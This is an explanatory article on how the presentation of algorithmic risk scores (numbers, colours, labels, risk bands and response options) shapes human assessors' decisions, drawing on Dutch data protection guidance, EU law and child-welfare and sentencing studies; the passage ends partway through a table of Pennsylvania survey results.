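# How interface design shapes human decisions made with algorithmic risk scores

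## Risk scores and the people who review them

An algorithmic risk score is a number, computed from data about a person or case, that estimates how likely a defined outcome is. The outcome might be an error in a benefit claim, a missed court date, a return to hospital or an unpaid loan. Public bodies, courts, hospitals and lenders use such scores. In many of these settings, a member of staff (the assessor) reviews the score and makes or confirms the decision.

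Assessors see the score in an interface, which here means everything they can see and click when handling a case. Designers decide whether the score appears as a figure or as a word such as "high", what colour it is, which answers the assessor can give and how much work it takes to disagree. Two offices could run the same algorithm on the same claims under the same law and still reach different decisions because their screens differ. Experiments and field studies are needed to find out how often that happens and which parts of the screen cause it.

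### From data to decision

A woman applies to a benefits office for help with her rent but leaves the address field empty, because a former partner has threatened her and her address is confidential. In the consultation draft of its guidance on human review, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) mentions this kind of empty field as a case where an algorithm can draw a wrong conclusion that a person could avoid.

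The office's tool turns the fields of the form, perhaps together with records from other agencies, into a score. It may use rules that staff wrote (add points if the address is missing) or machine learning, where a computer works out from past cases how much each input should count. Hand-written rules are still common. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), the annexes to a letter to the Dutch tax administration, describes the more than 100 tools that the administration uses to select cases for extra attention. Only a small number used machine learning to set or weight their criteria. For 40% of the tools, the criteria came from general experience, which the authority did not accept as a demonstrable justification. For fewer than 10%, they came from statistical analysis. An assessor who sees only the score cannot tell whether it comes from a validated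 model or a colleague's hunch.

The score is then compared with a cut-off, the value at which a case passes from one risk band to the next. The simplest arrangement has two bands, flagged and not flagged. A lower cut-off catches more wrong claims but also puts more sound ones under suspicion, so the office has to choose where to set it, usually based partly on how many staff are available for checking. The cut-off changes nothing about the woman's claim itself, but a claim that scores slightly lower than hers is treated as routine.

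The designer decides what the assessor sees next. The screen may show 0.83, "high risk", or a red bar, with or without a line explaining that the empty address field raised the score. Some tools also display a recommendation, which names an action such as "investigate" or "refuse". A decision by the assessor to depart from the recommendation is called an override. An experienced assessor knows why an address can be missing, but this helps the claimant only if the assessor can find out that the blank field caused the flag and has a suitable response available.

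Suppose the office handles 1,000 claims and 50 of them are wrong, meaning that the office should not pay them as they stand. The tool flags 100 claims, 25 of which are wrong.

| | Wrong claims | Sound claims | All claims | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 | 75 | 100 | 25% |
| Not flagged | 25 | 875 | 900 | 2.8% |
| All | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

A flagged claim therefore has a 25% chance of being wrong, against 2.8% for an unflagged one. The tool is informative, because an assessor who checks the 100 flagged claims can find 25 wrong ones, while 100 claims drawn at random would contain about five. But three-quarters of the flagged claims, including the woman's, are sound, and half of the wrong claims are not flagged.

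### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance means following the algorithm where it is wrong. An assessor who refuses every flagged claim turns down 75 people who were entitled to the money. If he also approves every unflagged claim without reading it, he pays 25 wrong claims. Psychologists call it a commission error when someone acts on a false signal, and an omission error when someone fails to act because no signal came. Both terms appear in the responses to the Dutch authority's draft, which are summarised in *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025).

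Under-reliance means not following the algorithm when it is right. An assessor who has seen one false alarm after another may start to clear flags without reading the file. He will be correct three times out of four, but he will pay 25 wrong claims that the tool had flagged. Under-reliance can also occur among the unflagged claims. An office that ignores the absence of a flag and fully checks all 900 of them carries out 36 checks for every wrong claim it finds, compared with four among the flagged claims.

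An assessor who always follows the tool makes 100 mistakes, refusing 75 sound claims and paying 25 wrong ones. An assessor who ignores it and pays every claim makes only 50. But losing the rent money and overpaying a stranger are different harms, so it is not obvious which failing is worse. An assessor who reads the 100 flagged claims and gets each of them right reduces the number of mistakes to 25, so the tool's benefit in this office depends on what the assessor does with the flags.

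As the example shows, the phrase "where the algorithm is wrong" suits a recommendation better than a score. The recommendation "refuse" is wrong on 75 of the flagged claims. But the statement that one flagged claim in four contains an error remains true of the group even when a particular claim turns out to be sound. And if the flag only means "look at this claim", an assessor who looks and then pays has followed it perfectly. Over-reliance on a score therefore comes partly from reading it as a stronger statement than it is, and the wording and look of the screen could plausibly encourage or discourage that reading.

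Over-reliance and under-reliance describe what an assessor did, while automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies that might explain it. Automation bias means accepting an automated output too readily, even against other evidence, and algorithm aversion means discounting an algorithm's output even when it is the more accurate source. One mistaken refusal does not establish automation bias, because the assessor might have refused the same claim without any tool. To show the bias, a researcher has to compare decisions on similar cases with and without the output, or with correct and incorrect outputs, and know which claims were in fact wrong. Offices rarely know this, because claimants may appeal when a sound claim is refused but do not appeal against payments they should not have received.

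In its draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens uses an imagined job interview to show how an automated output can sway someone's judgment. The interviewer thinks the candidate lacks leadership qualities, then learns that an algorithm rated the candidate's leadership at 9 based on the cover letter. He begins to doubt himself because he has only an impression to set against the algorithm's number. The authority also cites research by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray on live facial recognition in London. By its account, police officers overestimated the system's reliability three times more often than was justified. The draft gives no underlying counts, so the figure is better read as a sign that trained officers over-trust such systems than as a measure of how much. The authority writes that algorithm aversion often arises where algorithms make decisions about people, such as those on visas and loans.

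One person can show both tendencies. Some respondents to the consultation described what they called selective automation bias, in which an assessor follows the algorithm for one group and relies on his own judgment for another. In the benefits office, he might accept flags on claimants with foreign surnames and dismiss flags on the rest. His overall record could look balanced even though both groups received worse decisions than the tool and the assessor could have produced together.

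### When a human check counts in law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the only three exceptions: necessity for a contract with the person, permission by law, and explicit consent. The restriction does not apply if a human intervenes meaningfully, because the decision is then no longer solely automated.

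This gives organisations a motive to add a person at the end of the process whose only task is to click a button. European data protection authorities anticipated this. Their joint guidelines, which the Dutch authority quotes, require that oversight be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". If the check is only a token one, the decision still legally counts as solely automated.

The EU's Court of Justice took this further on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only computed the score while the lender had made the decision. The Court held that computing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender draws strongly on it. The ruling therefore depends on how much weight the score carries in the outcome. The Court did not quantify "strongly",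 so an office cannot learn from the judgment how often its assessors must disagree with a tool. But any interface feature that makes a score harder for assessors to reject also makes the score more likely to count as an automated decision.

Human review can fail badly. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, points to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, over which the government resigned in 2021. The risk system did not make the decisions, but thousands of families went into debt after accusations that followed from its assessments, and authorities placed more than a thousand children in care. The scandal had causes well beyond interface design, so it does not show which interface features cause harm.

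Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised the Dutch government on how Article 22 applies to automated risk selection. It concluded that a public body may select cases by algorithm without a specific law if it has examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand and a person then reviews the selected cases in a meaningful way. In an August 2025 letter to the tax administration, the authority wrote that human intervention is meaningful if a person's assessment, rather than the computer's, determines the consequences. The assessor needs access to all the relevant information, including individual circumstances, and must understand in outline how the tool selects cases. The assessor must also be able to go against the algorithm, do so when necessary, and avoid accepting its output as true too quickly. Citing its final guidance, the authority added that time pressure or an unclear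 system can hinder an employee so much that the decision may still legally count as solely automated.

The Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) reported human intervention for more than three-quarters of its tools and none for almost 15%; it did not know about the rest. The authority told the administration to find out whether the intervention was also meaningful. In its response, the administration said that one of the serious concerns put to it was that meaningful intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the administration could not yet demonstrate that it did.

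An assessor's override rate may not show whether he is overriding the right cases. The rate is among the monitoring metrics in the authority's final guidance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). Suppose the benefits tool recommends refusing 100 flagged claims, of which 75 are sound, and an assessor overrides it 75 times. He may have found exactly the 75 sound claims, or he may have picked 75 files at random, in which case he has paid about 19 wrong claims and refused about 19 sound ones. A very low rate is more informative. If he overrides only five times, he refuses 95 claims, and since no more than 25 of the flagged claims are wrong, at least 70 of his refusals are mistaken. The office can infer this only because it knows how often its flags are right.

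The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors the EU's own institutions, suggests a different check. Its *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with a high impact on people's rights, and that the organisation document how often the reviewers agree. Disagreement between two reviewers shows that at least one of them is mistaken about the case, which an override rate does not show. Agreement is weaker evidence, because if both looked at the same alarming screen first, it may have swayed them in the same direction.

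The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them, including their human-machine interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output, and to disregard or reverse that output. Systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits count as high-risk. For these uses, EU legislators have moved the start of the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so it does not bind anyone yet. It will also cover fewer tools than Article 22 of the GDPR, because a handful of hand-written rules may not meet the Act's definition of AI, whereas the GDPR covers any automated processing of personal data. Awareness is also a modest requirement, since an assessor who knows about automation bias can still give in to it late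 in the day with many files left to review.

### What the Dutch guidance claims about screens

The Dutch authority's guidance deals more directly with what the assessor sees. The authority put a draft out for comment in March 2025 and published the final version on 23 July 2025. The guidance is an aid for organisations and is not itself binding. It addresses both the people who design human review and the assessors who carry it out, and it groups its questions under human factors, technology and design, process, and governance. According to Digital Policy Alert, the final version calls for clear interfaces that prevent automation bias and present data in context. The authority's press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), notes that the guidance does not settle the legal questions of what counts as a "decision" or when one affects somebody "substantially".

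The March draft makes three claims about design that experiments could test. The authority drew on the European guidelines, scientific literature, some court decisions and its own staff's knowledge, but it cites no experiment to support any of these claims. They are reasoned advice from a regulator, and some are more plausible than others.

A red score in a fraud-detection tool can suggest that a person has committed fraud even when she has not, and a more neutral presentation gives the assessor a better chance of deciding objectively. In the benefits office, red would mark 75 sound claims along with the 25 wrong ones. The draft argues that colours carry associations, which few people would dispute. But the claim that these associations change decisions needs evidence, because assessors who handle such files every day may have stopped noticing the colour.

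The draft's point about yes-or-no choices is stronger, because part of it is close to a matter of logic. An interface that offers only two answers may rule out a tailored solution that the assessor could have reached before the tool was introduced. For example, a claimant might misplace a comma and so report an enormous rent. The draft uses this kind of slip to show what a person recognises at once as a typing error and an algorithm may treat as a sign of fraud. The sensible response is to correct the figure and pay. If the screen offers only "approve" and "refuse", the assessor can only overpay her or turn her away, even if he spots the error. How much an office loses this way depends on how often its staff used to find such solutions and on whether they can still telephone the claimant or amend the file outside the system.

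Finally, the authority holds that showing how a score was produced can help the assessor. A score of 0.5 means little to an assessor who does not know what it is based on or how other cases scored, so the draft suggests that the interface show the factors behind it. The line "address missing" might be enough for an assessor to clear the woman with the confidential address. Respondents to the consultation supported showing the reasoning, but some doubted that this is possible for machine-learning systems that search for complex patterns, and concluded that meaningful human intervention is impossible with such systems.

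Other passages in the same documents complicate this advice. The authority warns in the draft that too much data can overwhelm an assessor and that people give extra attention to whatever a display emphasises. Respondents to the consultation described a related problem, which they called "what you see is all there is", where people concentrate on visible information and neglect what is absent. A list of factors shows the assessor what the algorithm took into account, but it omits the threat from the former partner because nobody entered it. An assessor who works down the list to check the score may wrongly feel that he has examined the case.

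## What changes when a score is shown at all

If assessors decide the same way with and without a risk score, changing its colour or wording is unlikely to achieve much. The most direct way to test whether the score affects decisions is to show it to a randomly chosen group of assessors and compare their decisions with those of assessors who don't see it. Several child-protection agencies in the United States have let researchers do this, or something close to it, so there is evidence from trained staff deciding about real families.

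When a teacher, police officer or relative reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, the child welfare agency has to decide quickly whether to "screen in" the report and send an investigator. If staff "screen out" the report, the family often never learns of it.

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied team meetings during a randomised trial in Douglas County, Colorado. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran a separate trial in another Colorado county, with a tool developed by the same research centre. The Douglas County trial began in February 2019 and was planned to last one year, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*, while the other ran from November 2020 to March 2022. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms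 in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used a technical constraint in a large western county, where the score could appear only in morning sessions. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a randomised trial in Northampton County.

| Study | Assessors | What determined access to the score | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiermann and colleagues | Screening teams | Random assignment of teams | 207 referrals in recorded meetings |
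| Grimon and Mills | Screening teams | Random assignment of households | 4,681 children |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Screening teams | Morning or afternoon session | 12,243 child referrals after launch |
| Baron and colleagues | Supervisors | Random assignment | 4,752 child referrals |

The tools in the first three counties work similarly. They use several hundred facts from existing records, mostly about the family's earlier contact with child protection, to estimate how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years, and they give a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20. None uses the new report, so a child with a long file can score 20 when the new complaint is trivial, and a child nobody has reported before can score 1 on the day a teacher finds bruises. The tools also don't recommend an action, so a team that screens out a child with a high score isn't overriding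 a recommendation, and it may be relying on information the algorithm lacks.

### Two changed decisions in Douglas County

The Douglas County screen displayed the score on a dial, next to a chart of the predicted removal rate at each score. The predicted rate was under 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20. Each team first reviewed the family's history, read the new report and discussed it. Teams with access to the score opened it only after reaching an initial assessment, and were supposed to factor it into their final decision.

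Eiermann and colleagues transcribed recordings of 41 meetings, in which teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each referral. They found only two cases where a high score changed the final decision. In one, the team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked crucial information. After the team saw a score of 16, one caseworker urged the others to reconsider, and they discussed again whether cuts had come from scratching. In the other, the team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. A score of 20 made one caseworker uncomfortable with that decision, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open referral.

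Teams could see the score for only some of the 207 referrals, so "two in 207" understates how often a visible score changed a decision. Even so, Eiermann and colleagues describe such changes as rare. This may be partly because teams opened the score after they had discussed the referral and reached a conclusion, so changing the decision meant reopening the discussion.

The evaluation of the full trial, by three of the same researchers, found slightly more. Eiermann and colleagues summarise it as showing that teams with access were a little more likely to screen in high-risk cases. Grimon and Mills add that discussions became slightly shorter. They also say the trial could not establish whether children were better off, because the pandemic disrupted it and families were randomly assigned again each time someone reported them, so many moved between the two groups.

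### How teams dealt with the number

The transcripts help explain why so few decisions changed. When the score matched the team's view, the team welcomed it and went on to the next referral. Eiermann and colleagues did not see anyone question such a score. When the score disagreed, caseworkers usually looked for faults in the tool and kept their decision. One caseworker was surprised by a score but said it "doesn't really actually change my mind necessarily".

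Caseworkers mainly complained that the tool gave too much weight to the past, overreacted to particular factors such as parental drinking, and lacked context. In one case with a score of 19, they defended screening out the report because child protection had already investigated the old concerns. In another, they thought the score reflected allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight.

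Some of these objections were sound, since the tools do leave out the new report. But low scores leave it out too, and the teams did not raise this objection when a low score supported screening out. Other objections rested on a misunderstanding. Caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but this tool did not use them. The teams saw those records separately and largely lost track of which information the score included. All caseworkers had received three hours of training, although some admitted they had not read the materials. Assessors who do not know which data went into a score cannot tell whether their reason for setting it aside is good or just convenient.

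Scores in the middle of the range had little influence partly because the team had to screen the report in or out, and a score of 8 or 12 did not point clearly either way. One caseworker called 12 "a very neutral number". A team could have used the chart to choose a removal risk above which it would normally investigate, but the researchers found no team doing so, and caseworkers discussed only the 1-to-20 score. Staff in Grimon and Mills's county also passed over the percentage, which appeared in a corner of the screen. In both counties, the designers had provided the figure to give the score a meaning.

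### The same number of investigations, but different children

A score can have effects that a count of changed decisions misses, as the second Colorado trial illustrates. The trial randomly assigned each household, when it first came up, to have its score visible to teams or hidden, and kept that assignment if someone reported the household again. The screen listed a score for every child in the household and displayed the highest most prominently. Teams did not have to look at the scores, but their notes recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

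The teams screened in about 30% of children whether or not they could see the score. Seeing it did not lead them to investigate more of the high-scoring children, and the chance of an investigation hardly rose with the score in either group. Eiermann and colleagues had found a similar lack of association in Douglas County and took it as confirmation that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind. In the second county, however, the children whose scores the teams could see later had fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment.

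Children in the group without access to the score had an average of 0.17 injury admissions during the follow-up period. Access reduced this by about 0.03, or 21%. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Grimon and Mills also combined six types of hospital visit into an index of harm, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations. A difference at least that large would arise by chance a little under 5% of the time. They chose the six types in advance, but not the method of combining them. Most of the other methods they tried gave similar results, and the weakest result was borderline. They detected no effect on removals or on how often people reported the children again, though the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large effect on removals. The evidence of a benefit is encouraging but not conclusive.

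Showing a score can improve decisions without changing the number of investigations. Suppose a team receives 100 reports and can investigate 30. With the score, it drops five families who would have been fine and instead visits five whose children are in danger. The team still investigates 30 reports, but it protects more children.

Grimon and Mills tested for this by following the children whom the teams had screened out. The random draw made the two groups alike at the start, and the teams screened out about the same share of each. If the screened-out children later came to less harm in the group with access to the score, the teams must have become better at choosing whom to leave alone. Harm among these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Findings from the visits also suggested better choices.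 Investigators, who did not normally see the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had access to it and 6% when it did not.

The discussion notes point to a possible explanation. When the score was available, teams were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and also about four points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the family's history and left the team more time to consider what had changed. Keyword counts are a crude measure of attention, but the benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those with notes that mentioned uncertainty, where extra time should help most.

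Seeing any number, whatever its value, might have reminded teams to think about the family's history, and Grimon and Mills cannot rule this out. They report that for 11% of the children in the access group, the team tried to see the score but it was temporarily unavailable. These children fared about as well as the group without access, which suggests that merely opening the tool was not enough. The trial also cannot establish whether the layout mattered, because every team with access saw the same one. The prominent highest score might lead a team to judge a household by its most at-risk child, while the list of all the scores might have prompted the extra discussion of siblings. Testing this would take another trial with two versions of the screen.

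Showing the score may also have reduced racial disparities in the trial. Without the score, teams investigated Black children with below-median scores at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children with similar scores. When teams saw the score, the rates were comparable. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

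### Morning and afternoon sessions

The western county introduced its tool in December 2021. Teams had an hour to discuss up to four referrals, and the person leading a morning session could open a display showing the score, a risk band and a colour. The team could screen a referral out, send it to an informal assessment or order a formal investigation, which can put someone on a state register and bar them from certain jobs. If referrals had reached the two sessions at random, comparing the sessions would be almost as good as a trial.

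Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that access to the score modestly reduced the screening in of low-risk reports and moved some cases from formal investigation to informal assessment. In the regression with the most controls, low- and medium-risk reports were about nine percentage points less likely to be screened in when the team used the tool. The estimated differences for other risk bands were about four points or less. The effects faded over time, even though staff appeared to use the tool more. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff had either absorbed its predictions or learned to disregard them.

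These results need more caution than those of the randomised trials. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was 11 in both. The score may have led to more investigations, but the sessions might always have differed, since reports from schools, hospitals and relatives arrive at different times of day. Checking this would require knowing how large the gap was before the launch. The paper presents a method that compares the gap before and after, but its discussion of limitations says that unreliable timestamps made this kind of comparison impossible.

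The study has other inconsistencies. One passage attributes the overall result to higher screening-in rates for low-risk reports, the opposite of the main conclusion. One table links use of the tool to fewer repeat reports about the same children, and another links it to more. Team leaders could also choose whether to consult the score, so the cases where they consulted it may have differed from the rest. The study is stronger evidence that any effect on decisions was modest than that it went in a particular direction.

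The study also compared cases just above and just below each cut-off to test whether the colour and label mattered apart from the score. There was no clear change at most cut-offs, but where the screen turned from orange to red, teams screened in more cases and ordered more formal investigations.

Two studies differ on whether staff should follow the score more closely. Haim and Vaithianathan found that the score predicted later removals from home better than the teams' decisions did. Grimon and Mills estimated that staff with access to the score would do better than an algorithm deciding alone. At least part of the disagreement comes from the measure, because the developers trained the model to predict removals, which gives it an advantage when researchers judge it by removals. A screening team, however, is looking for children whom a visit would help. In the county Grimon and Mills studied,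 30% of the children with the highest score had already been investigated in the previous year, and another visit might have added little. A team that departs from the score in such a case is not necessarily relying on it too little.

### Weighing risk against other aims

In Baron and colleagues' trial, supervisors received the score alongside the standard case records. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for those at lower risk. There were also fewer later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

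A high score might lead to more intervention in two ways. It might correct the assessor's estimate of the danger, which is what the agency wants from the tool. Or his estimate might stay the same while he gives danger more weight against other aims, such as sparing a family an intrusive investigation. Such a shift in weight is plausible because the screen shows a figure for the risk but not for the harm of intervening. It would change the agency's policy without anyone having decided to change it. In the benefits office, an assessor might begin to refuse claims with a 25% chance of being wrong, when he would previously have paid them, because the screen now shows him the 25%.

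Some of the evidence fits this concern. Both changed decisions in Douglas County were towards more intervention, and Eiermann and colleagues think fear of missing a child in danger may explain the small rise in screening in for high-risk cases. In one meeting, caseworkers worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision to screen out a report "because of the score". A high score on file could be awkward for a team if the child later came to harm. But the second Colorado trial found no increase in investigations of high-scoring children, possibly because legal limits and staff numbers allowed few extra investigations.

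A researcher can't tell from decisions alone whether seeing a score changed how likely assessors thought the harm was or how much weight they gave to that risk. The researcher would also have to ask assessors to estimate that likelihood. If two groups gave the same estimate but the group that had seen the score intervened more often, the score would have changed the weight they gave to risk.

### Professionals and volunteers

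That kind of questioning is easier in an online experiment, where volunteers can judge the same cases under different conditions without affecting a real family. It is less clear whether the answers hold for professionals. Grimon and Mills doubt that findings from online experiments apply to complex social policy settings, and the Colorado meetings suggest several reasons why they might not.

The teams had information that the algorithm lacked. They could read the new report, judge how far to trust the person who made it, and consider services already helping the family. A volunteer who reads a short case description may have no information that the algorithm lacks, and relying on the score is then sensible. State law also constrained the professionals. In the second Colorado county, they had to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child had no history and a low score.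 They discussed each case with colleagues, any of whom could object. They also used the tool for months, long enough to form opinions about when it was wrong.

These differences suggest that a score will influence volunteers more than professionals, but fear of blame can have the opposite effect. Caseworkers, unlike volunteers, have reason to fear blame if a child comes to harm, which can make a high score hard to ignore. Professionals also differ from one another. Eiermann and colleagues point out that judges have more status and protection than caseworkers, who are often in the job for a fairly short time. The Douglas County teams had 12 minutes and several colleagues to consult, and had already reached a decision before they saw the score. Their resistance to it is therefore a poor guide to how an official would respond when working alone through a long list of benefit claims, with perhaps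 two minutes per file.

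## Numbers, risk bands and labels

Many risk tools first calculate a probability, which the screen can show as a percentage, a rank such as 1 to 20, a risk band or a single word. Points-based tools can also produce a percentage, because researchers can look up how often the outcome occurred in past cases with the same number of points.

### From a probability to a word

For example, the tool in the benefits office estimates that claim A has a 19% chance of being wrong, claim B 21% and claim C 60%. The office has set its cut-off at 20%.

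| Claim | Percentage | Rank (1 to 20) | Band | Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19% | 18 | Below 20% | Low |
| B | 21% | 19 | 20% or more | High |
| C | 60% | 20 | 20% or more | High |

The percentage keeps the most information, but it means little unless the assessor knows which outcome it refers to and over what period. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020), a review of the choices involved in building criminal justice risk tools, cites research in which the rate of violent reoffending was 15%, 31% or 43%, depending on whether the researchers counted new crimes over 3.5, 6 or 10 years. A bare percentage also hides how reliable the estimate is, because 21% looks the same whether it is based on thousands of similar claims or a dozen.

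A rank shows the order of the claims but not how far apart they are. A, B and C are each one step apart in rank, although A and B differ by two percentage points and B and C by 39. The steps of the Douglas County score were also uneven. However, ranks can be more reliable than percentages when a tool is used in a new place. In a town where half as many claims are wrong, the tool's percentages might be about twice as high as they should be, even if it still put the claims in the right order.

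A risk band hides the difference between B and C and makes A and B look further apart than they are. Out of 100 claims like A, 19 would be wrong, compared with 21 out of 100 like B. A label such as "high" also hides the cut-off, so the assessor has to guess the band's lower limit, which "20% or more" would have shown.

This loss can make checks less effective. Suppose that 90 of the office's 100 flagged claims have a risk of about 21% and the other ten about 60%, so that about 25 are wrong, as in the earlier example. An assessor has time to check only ten. If all 100 are labelled "high", he has to pick at random and can expect to find two or three wrong claims. If he sees the percentages, he can check the ten riskiest and expect to find six.

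An office that cannot check every file needs a cut-off for action, but it does not have to display risk bands. It could use a 20% cut-off to decide which files reach the assessor and still show him the percentage on each one.

### Who sets the cut-offs

The people who design the tool usually propose the bands, within the limits of the agency's budget. According to Greene and colleagues, they decide how many risk categories to use and how much the agency can realistically spend on each, and they typically discuss with others involved how bad each kind of mistake would be. For MnSTARR, a tool that helps Minnesota decide how closely to supervise people leaving prison, the designer chose four risk levels. The cut-offs differ by sex and type of crime, so two people with the same percentage can get different labels.

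After building a model, designers look at how many people fall into each band. If the spread does not suit the agency's resources, they may adjust the data or the model before the agency starts using it. Greene and colleagues describe this step in general terms and do not name an agency that redrew its bands this way. If the benefits office can check 100 of its 1,000 claims, it could sort them all by score and put the cut-off just below the hundredth. If half of the checking staff left, it could raise the cut-off until only 50 claims were flagged. The other 50 would then go from "high" to "low" although nothing about them had changed. An assessor who reads "high" as a description of the claimant may not realise that the label depends partly on staffing.

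An office could instead derive the cut-off from costs. Suppose a check costs €40 in staff time and would save €200 if the claim is wrong. The check pays for itself on average if the probability of an error is above 20%, because 20% of €200 is €40. In general, the cut-off is the cost of a check divided by the loss it would prevent. For a claim where €1,000 is at stake, the cut-off would be only 4%, so a single cut-off suits an office only if its claims have similar stakes. An assessor who sees "19%" on a large claim can take the amount at stake into account, while one who sees "low" will probably move on. Counting the distress of an honest claimant under investigation would raise the cost of a check, and with it the cut-off. How to count that distress is a policy decision that the office cannot derive from data on past claims.

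The number of bands also affects the label. In the 2018 Iowa case *State v. Gordon*, which Greene and colleagues cite, a pre-sentencing report rated the defendant "high risk" for another sexual offence on a tool with three bands, while a tool with five bands put him at "average risk". The two tools may also have weighted his record differently, so the number of bands may not explain the whole difference. A judge who sees only the two labels cannot tell whether the tools produced different estimates of his risk or attached different labels to similar estimates.

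### What readers take a label to mean

People attach very different numbers to the same word. Hilton, Carter and colleagues (2008), in *Does Using Nonnumerical Terms to Describe Risk Aid Violence Risk Communication?*, surveyed 60 forensic clinicians, who disagreed about what verbal risk terms meant. In medicine, the systematic review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* covers 24 studies that asked people to put numbers on such terms. On average, people took "rare" to mean 10% and "very likely" to mean 84%, but individual answers varied widely.

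McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, tested risk labels on 309 people who work in American juvenile courts. About 79% were probation officers and 15% judges or magistrates. Each read about Michael, a 15-year-old arrested for the first time, for simple assault. The researchers randomly varied his race and his risk level (low, moderate, high or very high), then asked participants how likely he was to commit another crime in the following year.

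The average estimates followed the intended order: 17% for "low", 37% for "moderate", 51% for "high" and about 54% for "very high". But individual answers ranged from 0% to 50% for "low" and went as low as 30% for "very high". Some participants therefore gave Michael a higher estimate when he was labelled "low" risk than others did when he was labelled "very high" risk.

The participants' estimates for Michael barely differed between "high" and "very high". But when they considered an unnamed youth at each of the four levels in turn, they estimated 61% for "high" and 73% for "very high". Comparing the labels may have helped them distinguish the two levels, whereas an assessor who opens a single file usually sees only one label.

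The participants then learned that Michael had violated his probation by testing positive for marijuana. On average, they estimated a 10.5% chance that they would revoke his probation and place him in a residential facility, or recommend doing so. The label had no detectable direct effect on this likelihood, and the type of sanction they chose did not depend on the label either. Because so few wanted to place him in a facility, a low-risk label could not have made them much more lenient.

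McPhee and colleagues argue that the label still influenced the decision indirectly. It raised the estimated risk, and participants who gave higher estimates were more willing to place Michael in a facility, by about 0.2 percentage points for each extra point of risk. The first link is well supported because participants were randomly assigned to labels. The second could have another explanation, since a strict probation officer might both expect more crime and favour placement. The reported figures are also inconsistent. The total effect should be the sum of the direct and indirect effects, but the paper gives −1.5 for both the total and the direct effect and 3.5 for the indirect effect. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that labels shape risk estimates, but only weak evidence about decisions.

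The researchers excluded another 221 people who failed at least one question about Michael's details. Of these, 123 failed the question about his risk level, and failures were more common among those who had seen "very high". The exclusions may have made the four groups less comparable. They also mean that the results describe only people who remembered the label, while many assessors in a busy office may not take it in.

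No one in this experiment saw a percentage, so the results cannot show whether a percentage would have worked better. Percentages seem to be rare in these courts. Only 33 participants said their local risk reports included one, and 18 of them worked in states where, according to the researchers, the tools did not give percentages.

### Giving judges and lawyers the percentage

An experiment in Pennsylvania shows how criminal justice professionals act when they have the figure. A 2010 law required the state's sentencing commission to adopt a risk tool, and the commission wanted to know how best to present the results. Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues invited court professionals in four counties to take an online survey, reported in *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania* (2016). About one in five completed it. The 200 participants included 24 judges, 57 prosecutors,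 30 public defenders and 73 probation officers.

Participants read one-page summaries of six real offenders and estimated each one's chance of rearrest within three years. They then saw the offender's score on the tool, from 0 to 14, and a list of the rearrest rates for all possible scores, with the rate for the offender's score highlighted. After that, they estimated the risk again and chose a sentence.

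The researchers varied how much detail came with the score. Some participants saw only the total, others also saw the points for each factor that had counted against the offender, and a third group saw the points for all eight factors. Half of each group saw the rearrest rates in a table and half in a bar graph, making six formats. None of the formats replaced the rate with a band or a word.

| Offender | Rearrest rate for the score | Average estimate before | Average estimate after |
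|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary 1 | 69% | 72.0% | 73.5% |
| Burglary 2 | 47% | 63.7% | 61.2% |
| Theft 1 | 26% | 34.9% | 31.4% |
| Theft 2 | 69% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| Drugs 1 | 33% | 47.6% | 44.6% |
| Drugs 2 | 26% | 63.7% | 50.1% |

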